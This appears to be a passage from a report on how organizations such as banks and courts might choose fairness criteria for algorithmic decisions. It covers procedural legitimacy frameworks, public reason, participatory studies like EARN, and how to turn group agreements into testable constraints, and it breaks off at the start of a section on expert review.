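When an employer ranks applicants, the effect of a small bias also depends on how many people it selects. Suppose two equally large groups have ratings that follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer interviews the top half of applicants, it selects 54% of one group and 46% of the other, a ratio of 0.85. If it interviews the top tenth, it selects 11.7% and 8.3%, a ratio of 0.70. The same ratings pass the four-fifths rule in the first case and fail it in the second, so the employer should decide how many people to interview before it tests for parity.

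## When a fair procedure can justify a disputed choice

Moral argument can rule out some fairness criteria and still leave several that reasonable people defend. Suppose the bank in the lending example establishes that its records are accurate, that women repay less often because more of them are single parents, and that default harms borrowers but doesn't ruin them. Two directors agree on all the facts but want different criteria. One wants equal true positive rates, so that men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan. The other wants approval rates closer to parity, because women should not lose loans over an unjust division of childcare. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) explains how a conception of fairness, such as Rawls's, can lead to a particular metric, but the directors hold different conceptions, which can lead to different metrics. The bank still has to decide,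 and the director who loses will ask why they should accept the result. One possible answer is that the bank chose by a fair procedure.

### Correctness and legitimacy

A procedure might provide evidence that a choice is correct or make the choice legitimate, meaning that people who disagree with it have reason to accept it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, illustrates the difference with a criminal trial. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate and still believe the defendant committed the crime.

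The case for treating a procedure's result as evidence is that people with varied experience notice more than a few executives do. *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) applies this argument to rules for AI. How much this helps depends on how well and how independently the people judge. If each of 11 panel members independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two criteria, a majority picks it 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority picks it 25% of the time, less often than a single member would. If they all rely on the same misleading briefing, adding members hardly helps. A bank can check a forecaster's record against what happened, but nobody has an agreed list of correct fairness criteria against which to check a panel's choices, so agreement on a panel is weak evidence that its criterion is right. Panels can provide better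 evidence about facts, such as what happens to a family after a bank refuses it a loan.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base legitimacy on how people relate to each other, so it doesn't depend on the panel being right more often than the bank. They follow the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no comparable power in return. On this view, an organization owes affected people a real say even if their contribution does not improve the outcome. Wielinga and Buijsman also cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavorable one, when they thought the process was fair. Those studies measure whether people accept decisions, not whether they have good reason to, and people might accept a bad criterion because an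 official was attentive to them.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The most developed proposal for choosing fairness criteria this way comes from healthcare. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness", a set of conditions for deciding which treatments a health insurer or public health service should cover. No budget can cover everything patients reasonably ask for, and no agreed principle is precise enough to rank their claims. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for testing the framework in the English health service, the framework's central premise is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

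Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a fairness criterion is the same kind of problem. The impossibility results constrain an organization as the limited budget does, since satisfying one group's reasonable claim may require refusing another's. Wong gives two reasons for involving the people on both sides. Imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong unless something justifies it, and in a democracy people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.

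Wong adapts four conditions from Daniels and Sabin. One of them, publicity, requires the organization to publish its criterion and its reasons. Wong adds that the organization must explain in plain language what the choice means for each group, and considers the system illegitimate if it fails to. A bank could not just say, "We equalize true positive rates within a tolerance of 10 points." It would have to say that it refuses 20 of every 100 women who would repay and 10 of every 100 such men, and explain why it accepts the difference. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) likewise argues that policymakers should disclose the compromises they made, which the label "fair" can hide. Wong credits Northpointe with meeting the condition when it published its reasons for favoring predictive parity. But Northpointe published them only after ProPublica's criticism,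 when courts had already used the scores. Companies may also be unable to report effects on each group if the law restricts the data they can hold on group membership.

The relevance condition requires reasons that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant, and an obvious way to test this is to include a wide range of affected people in the discussion. A bank could not defend a criterion by saying that it was the cheapest to implement. Good evidence alone is not enough either. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of a Canadian program to manage waiting times for treatment, found that the program only partly met the condition. Officials tried to rely on scientific evidence but never stated their reasons explicitly or applied them consistently. They also left the public out, so they could not know whether patients would have considered the same reasons relevant.

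Under Wong's revision and appeals condition, people must be able to challenge the choice of fairness criterion, even if they had no part in making it. The organization must also be able to change the criterion when new evidence or arguments appear. This goes further than the appeals most organizations offer. A woman who proves on appeal that she can repay a loan may get it, but the criterion stays in place for the next applicant.

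The regulation condition requires someone to enforce the other three. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes a version of the framework that allows either voluntary or public regulation. Wong insists on regulation by public agencies for private companies. Without outside enforcement, a bank could drop the procedure as soon as the bank disliked a result.

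### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) uses political philosophy to address the relevance condition's problem. For Binns, an organization is accountable if it must justify its decisions to the people affected and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if each applicant's standards prevail, a single applicant can reject even the most careful system.

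Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that rules binding everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Even if the Pope knew God's will, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Some online lenders consider whether applicants use capital letters correctly on application forms. Under public reason, the fact that this predicts repayment may not be enough to justify the practice, because people can reasonably disagree about whether correlation alone justifies refusing someone a loan.

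The same standard also rules out some complaints. Binns imagines landlords who used to favor tenants of one religion, and a scoring system whose developers removed that bias from its data. A tenant who has lost the old advantage cannot demand it back, because not everyone could accept religious membership as a reason for better housing.

Public reason excludes bad arguments on both sides of a dispute, but more than one good argument often remains. In the COMPAS dispute, neither the argument for predictive parity nor the one for equal false positive rates depends on a controversial doctrine. Binns can explain why a court should ignore a vendor's appeal to its own profits, but not why it should accept one of these two arguments over the other.

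### Who counts as fair-minded

The relevance condition depends on the word "fair-minded", which Daniels and Sabin leave undefined. They compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game. The term is usually taken to mean people who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other. But a bank that chooses the participants can describe anyone who objects as unreasonable.

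Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, also objects that the framework lets decision makers sacrifice some individuals for the benefit of a group on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and leaves them to settle frequent conflicts of values by intuition. Badano would replace the relevance condition with a duty to seek "rationales that each reasonable person can accept", where reasonable people are those who want decisions that everyone similarly motivated can accept. Wong explains that, since any choice has losers, decision makers should look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. They may not override those people's claims by appealing to society's overall efficiency.

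The two-group example from the start of the report shows what this changes. Suppose courts detain everyone the model flags, and the outcome it predicts is reoffending. People in group A who would not reoffend then run a higher risk of detention than those in group B. There are three options:

| Option | Needless detentions, A and B | Reoffenders detained, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 80 and 40 | 320 and 160 |
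| Raise group B's false positive rate to 13.3% | 80 and 107 | 320 and 160 |
| Lower group A's false positive rate to 5% | 30 and 40 | 120 and 160 |

Badano's rule eliminates the second option because it harms people in group B and helps nobody. Choosing between the other two is harder because the third spares 50 people from group A a needless detention but releases 200 more who will reoffend. Badano's rule requires the court to compare the complaint of one person facing needless detention with that of one victim whom detention would have protected, whereas adding up the harms might favor keeping the model. The detainee's complaint is stronger if the offenses are mostly shoplifting, but the victim's may be stronger if they are violent.

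The answer also depends on whether complaints concern risks or actual harm. Under the third option, people who would not reoffend face at most a 5% risk of detention, which is a clear improvement for group A. But courts still detain 70 people needlessly, and each suffers as much as someone needlessly detained under the first option. Wong mentions the distinction between risk and actual harm but does not pursue it.

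Badano's rule is more definite than "fair-minded" because it adds a moral principle, but utilitarians reject that principle and would add up the harms instead. The framework was appealing because people could agree on a process while disagreeing about principles. This becomes less true as the rule for admissible reasons becomes more precise. Wong also warns that both versions may exclude people who don't express themselves in formal arguments, and that pressure to agree can suppress real differences. Following Young, Wong suggests making room for personal stories and other ways of speaking.

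### Majorities and burdens

In a vote between two criteria, the larger group can choose the one that puts more of the errors on the smaller group. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2023) argues that broader participation is the wrong remedy for algorithmic injustice, and Lin reports Himmelreich's concern that majority rule may silence people who are already marginalized. Drawing participants by lot does not solve this, because a panel of 12 people drawn at random has a 28% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

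Wong replies that a fair procedure consists of exchanging reasons rather than counting preferences. One research group asked people online to vote on which personal characteristics a model could fairly use, and designed the model accordingly. Wong considers this insufficient because the voters didn't have to respond to one another's reasons. Wielinga and Buijsman add that oppressed groups need representatives whose views have real influence, and that organizers should record those views so that others can check how they were handled.

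Deliberation is a structured exchange of reasons that aims at a decision participants can accept. It can still produce an unjust choice if all the participants share a prejudice. Wong's framework does not claim to justify such a choice, because it assumes that the competing interests and preferences are morally justifiable. For the bank, a panel may therefore choose between equal true positive rates and parity, but it may not approve ignoring women's repayment records. Moral argument and law must first establish which options are defensible.

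Participation also takes time and money, which the most disadvantaged people often lack. Himmelreich argues that this creates new injustices. Wielinga and Buijsman share this concern and cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares constantly asking excluded groups to explain their exclusion with expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. People who receive benefits may also feel unable to refuse an invitation from the agency that pays them. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and giving them control over how an organization uses a system, which takes less of their labor than helping to design it. They think an organization that cannot give participants real influence should not ask for their time and should learn about their needs in other ways. Asking anyway may amount to what Lin calls "democracy washing", in which a democratic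 label discourages people from looking closely at what a company does.

### Leaving the choice to law or elected bodies

Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant, because democratic institutions already govern the organizations that use AI. There is a good case for leaving some choices to those institutions. A legislature answers to all voters, including those who have no time to attend meetings, and its rules bind every court and bank. If each county chose its own criterion for risk scores, a defendant's chance of needless detention would depend on where the police made the arrest. Courts can also enforce legal rights even when a majority objects.

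Lawmakers often avoid choosing which values should take priority. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, imagine a court system comparing three risk scores. Option A is fairly accurate but overstates the risk of Black and male defendants more often. Option B makes errors equally often for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky find promises of accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias in American and European policy documents, but no ranking of these values, so critics can attack a developer for giving up any of them. They propose that where the law sets no priority, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as fair enough, provided the system isn't needlessly bad in any respect.

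This standard protects careful developers from criticism they could not have avoided. It does less for a defendant who would have preferred another option, because it requires only that the developer think hard about the choice. The defendant learns that the developer did so, but may never hear the reasons or have a chance to answer them.

General laws leave many decisions open even when lawmakers do their job. Wielinga and Buijsman note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Binns adds that lawmakers cannot anticipate how every system will develop, and that having to justify a particular system can reveal unnoticed legal violations. Lin points out that legislatures may also lack technical expertise or favor industry and the wealthy.

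Legislatures are best placed to settle questions that arise everywhere or involve basic rights, such as whether courts may detain people based on a prediction. The organization and the people affected are better placed to settle questions that depend on local facts, such as the tolerance for a particular benefit or loan. An organization that leaves the choice to law should be able to cite the rule that determines it, because a general ban on discrimination rarely specifies which error rate to equalize.

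### Whether to build the system at all

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that choosing among metrics is too narrow a question, even if everyone affected takes part. A risk score that predicted every new arrest perfectly would satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, which would settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. But if courts detained everyone the score rated as high risk, they would detain 51% of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data and 39% of the white defendants. Green argues that this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create.

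As an alternative, Green proposes first asking whether differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make it worse. If neither is true, Green accepts the usual fairness metrics. Otherwise, Green argues that reformers should try to reduce the differences themselves and the harm that unfavorable decisions cause, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. For pretrial detention, they could expand access to education and affordable housing, which reduces crime, and offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Algorithms could still be useful, for example in clearing old criminal records. Green wants the public to decide democratically how to reform such policies and whether to use algorithms at all.

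This is only partly the escape from the impossibility results that Green describes. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the same criteria still conflict, though the conflict matters less if a high-risk rating no longer leads to jail. The officials who choose a risk score usually cannot reform housing policy, and courts must decide about defendants in the meantime. But these officials can often decline to buy the score.

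Bambauer and Zarsky, who are much more sympathetic to developers, also start by asking whether to sort people at all. An organization could use a lottery or a queue, or give everyone the same thing. American law already limits sorting by forbidding health insurers to consider preexisting conditions, even though these predict medical costs. A lottery may be better when an organization's measures of merit or need are too unreliable to separate people fairly.

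If people can choose only between two versions of a system, their choice does not show that they accept the system, because they may object to both versions and pick the less harmful one. A fair procedure must also let people reject the system outright, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with the city's welfare model.

### A test for procedures

The four conditions and Green's objection lead to five questions about any procedure, whether a company's ethics board, a citizens' panel or a parliamentary committee carried it out. If the answer to any of them is no, the criterion may still be good, but the organization has to defend it by moral argument rather than by pointing to how it was chosen.

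1. Can affected people find out which criterion the organization chose, why, and what it means for each group, in language they understand?
2. Did the organization answer the strongest objections of the people its choice treats worst, with reasons they could accept and not just a vote count or a claim about total benefits?
3. Can people challenge the criterion itself, including those who had no part in choosing it, and does someone have the power to change it?
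4. Can someone outside the organization enforce the first three requirements?
5. Could the procedure have ended in a decision not to build or use the system? If the organization had already signed the contract, or the participants could discuss only which metric to use, the answer is no.

If a bank polls 10,000 customers on two fairness criteria, publishes the result with a clear explanation and adopts the winner, it passes the first question. It fails the second if nobody answered the losing side's objections, and it fails the fifth because the poll did not let customers choose to do without the model.

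## Choosing a criterion with the people affected

A bank that wants affected people to help choose its fairness criterion has to find them, explain the options, ask what each person thinks, help the group decide and turn the decision into something developers can test. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that covers most of these steps. EARN stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate.

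The researchers tested the process with 18 people who had no background in AI, using a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In a one-hour individual session, each participant learned about eight fairness criteria, ranked their three favorites, set tolerances and gave reasons. The researchers then split people with similar preferences across three teams of six, so that each team would have something to negotiate. In a second one-hour session, each team reviewed the criteria together and tried to reach a decision that every member approved.

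### Whom to recruit

Luo and colleagues found their participants through public and university social media and gave each a £20 voucher. The participants were 18 to 47 years old, with varied jobs and nationalities, and counted as affected because anyone may apply for a loan one day. None of them had anything at stake in this model's ratings. A real bank can do better by inviting people it has refused and borrowers who have defaulted, since it knows who they are. It could also invite extra people from small minorities. If borrowers might worry that their answers will affect their accounts, a debt advice charity could send the invitations.

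Organizations sometimes consult their own staff instead. Kiva, a nonprofit that passes small loans from 2.1 million individual lenders to borrowers in 79 countries, uses algorithms to recommend loans to lenders. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The groups discussed which loans to show a new lender and which to recommend by email to an existing one, and each group chose three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders lend again and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or are close to their funding goal.

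No borrowers or lenders took part. Privacy rules kept the researchers from accessing lender information, and involving borrowers around the world would have raised logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They chose employees instead, because employees will decide what Kiva does next and many of them know one outside group well. The employees raised concerns that no standard criterion covers, such as whether a clear photo of a smiling face gives one borrower an unfair advantage over another. But their choice of returning lenders as an indicator shows what can go wrong when affected people are absent. One employee argued, with no borrowers there to object, that returning lenders ultimately mean more loans for borrowers. That may be true of borrowers overall, but a borrower whose loan the algorithm rarely shows may gain nothing.

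Staff don't necessarily understand fairness metrics better than the people they make decisions about. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard showing four fairness metrics for a job-matching system. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the dashboard.

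A small group can suggest reasons developers have overlooked, but it can't show how common a view is. In the EARN study, 7 of the 18 participants ranked the same criterion first. These participants were volunteers, and even with a random sample of that size, the 95% interval for the share of people who rank it first would run from 20% to 61%.

### Explaining the criteria without mathematics

The software that Luo and colleagues built for EARN explains each criterion in words and bar charts, then with pictures of individual applicants. For equal false positive rates, it sorts the 200 test applicants into colored boxes by age group, real credit rating and predicted rating, and shows the calculation with the boxes in place of symbols. Participants could click on any applicant to see their full record.

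Two of the eight criteria are new to this report. Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates only among people who share some relevant characteristic, such as the same type of job. Consistency, a version of individual fairness, checks whether the model treats each applicant like the five most similar applicants. The table lists all eight as questions about men and women, with the number of participants who ranked each first. Two participants tied counterfactual fairness with consistency for first place, so the numbers add up to 20.

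| Criterion | Question about the model | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Does it give men and women good ratings equally often? | 0 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Does it do so among men and women with the same type of job or credit history? | 7 |
| Equal true positive rates | Does it do so among people whose credit really is good? | 1 |
| Equal false positive rates | Does it do so among people whose credit really is bad? | 0 |
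| Equal error rates | Does it do so in both of these groups? | 1 |
| Predictive parity | Is a good rating equally likely to be right for men and women? | 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the rating stay the same if the record gave another gender? | 6 |
| Consistency | Do the most similar applicants get the same rating? | 5 |

People who favored conditional statistical parity wanted to compare applicants on things that matter for a loan. Supporters of the two individual criteria thought group averages overlook differences between people. Statistical parity, which Luo and colleagues describe as the most widely used criterion in research, was nobody's first choice, and only two people ranked it at all.

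How organizers explain a criterion can affect who supports it. The software tested counterfactual fairness by changing only the gender or age in an applicant's record, without using a causal model. A model that never receives an applicant's gender automatically passes this test for gender, even if it gives lower ratings to applicants from jobs that mostly women do. Several participants liked the criterion because it seemed to make gender irrelevant, which the test can't guarantee. One participant did notice that changing a record barely affected the ratings, despite a clear gap between age groups.

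Wording matters even when the mathematics is identical. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) reports that people had significantly more trouble understanding equal true positive rates, expressed as equal false negative rates, than the other definitions tested. People who understood less also tended to object less, so a confused participant's silence can be mistaken for consent. Similarly, in an experiment with more than 160 online workers, Dodge, Liao and colleagues found in *Explaining Models* (2019) that some styles of explaining a model's decisions made the model seem less fair, and that different styles exposed different fairness problems.

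Organizers can't rely on participants to say when they are confused. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, 42 of 70 people correctly named the group that the job-matching system treated worst, but after using the dashboard, the median score on a test of understanding was only 43%. Those who found the right group had spent longer on the task but had not understood the metrics better than the others. People's confidence in their understanding correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

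Verheyden and colleagues therefore recommend short comprehension checks, and suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the metrics. The checks are a good idea, but the weighting is risky. The 2020 study found that education predicts comprehension, so weighting opinions by test scores would give educated people more influence over decisions that may do more harm to less educated people. It is better to respond to a wrong answer by explaining the metric again. Specialists also make mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues give the belief that a high impact ratio indicates fairness as an example of a misunderstanding, but that belief is correct under their own definition of the ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favored group.

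### Asking each person before the group meets

Individual sessions let people form a view before they hear from anyone more confident, and give the organizers a record of each person's initial view. In the EARN study, the gap that participants would tolerate between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged 9.3. For subgroups such as young women, the average was 13.0 points, because some participants thought that comparisons involving more characteristics should be allowed larger gaps.

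Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked more detailed questions in the same credit-rating setting. Participants first chose the features (pieces of information about an applicant) on which the model should not discriminate, then chose a criterion and a tolerance for each one. The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed the answers of 26, who produced 128 pairs of features and criteria.

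Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different features. One chose consistency for credit history, equal true positive rates for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and a self-made criterion for the purpose of the loan. Many also worried about features that no discrimination law covers. Fifteen wanted to check for unfairness related to whether an applicant had a telephone, and one of them called telephone ownership "nonsense" as a basis for judging credit. Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice, with 31 of the 128 pairs. Criteria that participants made themselves, mostly by combining existing ones, came second with 28. Again, nobody chose statistical parity on its own.

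The most common pairs had strict average tolerances, from 3.2% for equal error rates between foreign workers and others to 6.0% for counterfactual fairness with respect to age. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with a legal benchmark of 20% and a common industry standard of 10%, but the legal benchmark is a ratio, whereas the tolerances are differences in percentage points. Under the four-fifths rule, a bank that approves 70% of the most favored group can have an approval rate up to 14 points lower for another group, while a bank that approves 20% is allowed a gap of only 4 points. A tolerance of 5 points is therefore stricter than the rule at the first bank and looser at the second. The percentages also mean different things for different criteria. A tolerance of 6% for counterfactual fairness lets the model treat 6 in every 100 applicants differently because of their age, which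 some people might find worse than a 6-point gap in error rates.

The researchers' wording may also have encouraged low numbers. They asked participants for the maximum level of unfairness they would accept and explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result. Few people want to accept unfairness, and the question left out what anyone would lose if a gap were closed. A bank could instead show people how many reliable applicants each of several versions of its model refuses and how many borrowers default, then ask which versions are acceptable.

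Participants' views can change within a single session. After they had chosen their criteria, the researcher told them that criteria can conflict and let them reorder their lists, and 10 of the 26 changed their priorities. Organizers should therefore ask participants for their priorities at least twice.

Luo and colleagues were studying the fairness of outcomes, so they left out of their analysis four people who thought a fair model judges applicants on their ability to repay, and some answers from three others who wanted the model not to use certain features at all. Similar views turned out to be common when the researchers later allowed for them.

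### Letting people write their own criteria

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 18 new participants first said in their own words what would make a credit rating fair. A researcher then explained the eight existing criteria as examples, and participants built their own with software that assembles formulas from menus. If the software couldn't express an idea, the researcher wrote code for it on the spot. Participants produced 47 criteria in total, in sessions of about 95 minutes each.

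| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing criterion | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers get good ratings as often as others |
| A combination of existing criteria | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new criterion for outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit who want short loans, foreign workers get good ratings as often as others |
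| A rule about features | 18 | The model does not use gender, foreign worker status or telephone |

The largest category consists of rules about what the model may consider, and 12 of the 18 participants wrote at least one. They could not have expressed this concern by choosing from a list of outcome criteria. The rules are easy to understand and often easy to check, but they may not achieve what the participants want. A model that does not use gender can still use features related to it. One participant required credit history to have a larger weight than any other feature. In the simple type of model used here, a feature's weight depends on its unit of measurement. For example, developers can record savings in thousands of euros instead of euros and multiply the weight by 1,000 without changing anyone's rating. Developers would therefore have to agree with the participant on a better measure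 of influence.

The criterion about foreign workers shows how a plain statement becomes a test. The participant chose whom to compare (foreign workers and others), narrowed the comparison to people with bad credit who wanted short loans, and named the result that should be equal (a good rating). In symbols:

P(good rating | bad credit, short loan, foreign worker) = P(good rating | bad credit, short loan, not a foreign worker)

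The participant then set a tolerance. Participants with several criteria could also decide how many had to pass, or which ones mattered most.

Mistakes can happen at each step. Luo and colleagues describe this participant's short loans as lasting up to a year, but their formula covers durations from 0 to 24, and the data set records duration in months. To catch such errors, a facilitator can read the finished test back in everyday language and show the participant a few applicants it includes and a few it excludes.

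On a ten-question quiz afterwards, participants scored 89% on average, about twice the median score in Verheyden and colleagues' study of the FairAware dashboard. Personal help from a researcher may explain part of the difference. But this quiz was multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, while most of the FairAware questions required written answers.

### What people know about group differences

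*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) showed that people judge the same model differently depending on what they know about the groups. Participants read about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

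Participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate or when participants knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed by 10 points in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. But if the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the ratings of the three systems no longer differed significantly, perhaps because participants then attributed the accuracy gap to the difference in data.

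The preference for keeping the difference is odd, because the system with 88% accuracy for everyone is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B. The experiment shows how strongly a briefing can influence people but, given these explanations, it doesn't show that they want worse care for one group.

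The results come from 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. Another 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as rushing or answering repeated questions inconsistently. Most of the 85 had some technical background. The researchers also showed them differences in accuracy, not in base rates, so their answers may not apply to disputes like the one about COMPAS.

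If the bank in the lending example tells participants only that women repay less often, it could bias their choice of criterion. It should also tell them what it does and doesn't know about the reasons. If the cause is uncertain, it can ask which criterion they would want if lenders had been lenient with men, and which they would want if single parenthood explained the gap.

### Reaching a decision as a group

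The three EARN teams negotiated without help from the researchers, and each went about it differently.

Team 1 eliminated the least popular criteria by vote and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After a discussion, it agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness to reconsider the case of anyone who complained.

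In Team 2, members took turns explaining their favorite criteria, and nobody changed their mind. They then tried to vote on a shared top three, but failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. One member proposed a compromise, and the team settled on conditional statistical parity followed by both individual criteria.

Team 3, which was missing a member, held a debate. Two people dominated it, one leading the case for counterfactual fairness and the other for conditional statistical parity. The team decided to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

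All three teams reached agreement by combining conditional statistical parity with at least one individual criterion, but four of the 17 people who attended did not get their first choice. Two had preferred consistency, one equal true positive rates and one equal error rates. For teams that cannot agree, Luo and colleagues suggest giving three points to each person's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Across all 18 participants, this gives conditional statistical parity 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Such scores can be misleading when similar options split the vote, and consistency and counterfactual fairness, both individual criteria, have 44 points together. But conditional statistical parity also beats each of them when the rankings are compared directly, by 12 to 6 against consistency and by 11 to 6 against counterfactual fairness.

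Under the same scoring, the individual rankings of Team 3's members add up to 10 points for conditional statistical parity, 7 for consistency and 6 for counterfactual fairness, yet the team put counterfactual fairness first. One member who supported counterfactual fairness in the debate had not ranked it in the top three and had placed conditional statistical parity second. This person may have heard a convincing argument or may have given way to a forceful speaker. Luo and colleagues recorded the discussion and the team's decision, but a new private ranking from each member after the debate would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

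A bank that runs such a session should appoint a facilitator to make sure everyone speaks, and should collect private rankings before and after. It doesn't have to require unanimity, which led to deadlock in Team 2 and can put pressure on the last person who disagrees. *FairPlay* (2025) describes "soft" consensus, which measures how much people agree and allows for partial agreement. The bank could then report, for example, that nine of twelve members supported a criterion, two could live with it and one objected, and state what the objection was.

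### Turning the agreement into a constraint or a test

An agreement like Team 1's still leaves developers to decide which groups to compare, which characteristics make applicants comparable, how large a gap to tolerate and what to do if the two criteria conflict. If the developers settle these questions alone, they may make the choice that the participants thought they had already made themselves.

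The developers may have too little data to test the agreement. Suppose they compare men and women in two age groups and four types of job. The 200 test applicants then fall into 16 cells of 12 or 13 people each. If the model gives about 70% of applicants a good rating, the gap between two cells has a margin of error of about 36 percentage points, far more than the 13 points that participants would tolerate on average. The developers can collect more data or ask the team which comparisons matter most.

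Under Team 1's rule for complaints, the bank would reject every complaint of gender bias if it left gender out of its model, because changing the gender in a complainant's record could then never change the rating. The team presumably wanted complaints to get a real review, which requires a person who can examine the whole case.

Criteria that sound compatible can also conflict. One participant in the study of self-made criteria required that changing an applicant's gender never change the rating, and that men and women get good ratings equally often. Suppose a model looks only at savings and gives good ratings to 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. It meets the first requirement but misses the second by 15 percentage points. If the developers lower the savings threshold for women until 60 of them get good ratings, the model meets the second requirement. But 15 of those women would have had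 bad ratings as men, so the model now violates the first. To meet both, it would have to use different information, which might make it less accurate. The developers should show participants these options and ask which requirement takes priority if meeting both is impossible or would reduce accuracy too much.

Combining many people's criteria makes the choice harder. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could adopt the most popular pairs of features and criteria, or search for a model that balances everyone's demands. Adopting the most popular pairs can leave a minority's serious complaint unaddressed, while balancing demands requires someone to decide how much weight each one gets.

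Once the participants have settled these points, developers can impose the criterion as a constraint in training and check it on new data. They should then show the participants the resulting model, including who gained and who lost. Participants in the three credit-rating studies assessed an existing model and never saw one trained to meet their demands. Someone who asked for equal true positive rates might reconsider after learning that the developers equalized them by refusing credit to more men who would have repaid it.

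### What the result can support

A bank that only interviews people one at a time can report what the participants wanted and why, as the researchers did with the 128 pairs, and can use their reasons when it defends a criterion. But it can't say that its customers chose the criterion, because the participants never had to answer one another's objections and may not resemble the customers.

A reasoned agreement is stronger evidence that people with different views can accept a criterion, but it requires participants who understood the options, heard the best objections and felt free to refuse. The EARN teams met some of these requirements, since they exchanged reasons and approved a joint result. But Verheyden and colleagues point out that earlier tools of this kind, including EARN's, had not been tested for whether people understood the metrics, and two speakers dominated one of the teams.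 Employees in the Kiva workshops agreed on what to monitor, which is useful for running the platform but is little evidence of what borrowers would accept.

With a mandate, the bank could rightly say that affected people had authorized its choice. None of these studies produced one, and a larger sample alone would not have done so, because nobody had given the participants authority to decide for others. To seek a mandate, the bank would need representatives whom affected people could choose and replace. It would also have to commit in advance to following the representatives' decision, even if that decision was not to use the model.

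## Expert review and the written justification

A panel of affected people can agree on a fairness criterion without knowing whether the recorded outcomes are reliable, whether the test sample was large enough or whether the law permits the model. An organization needs experts to answer these questions, both before the panel meets and after the developers have built what the panel asked for. The organization then has to write the choice down so that people who were not involved can check it.

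### What experts can settle

A statistician can calculate a margin of error, a lawyer can establish whether a model may use nationality, and a debt adviser knows what happens to a family whose payment arrives three weeks late. Such questions have right and wrong answers, and training or experience makes a right answer more likely. But these answers don't determine how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

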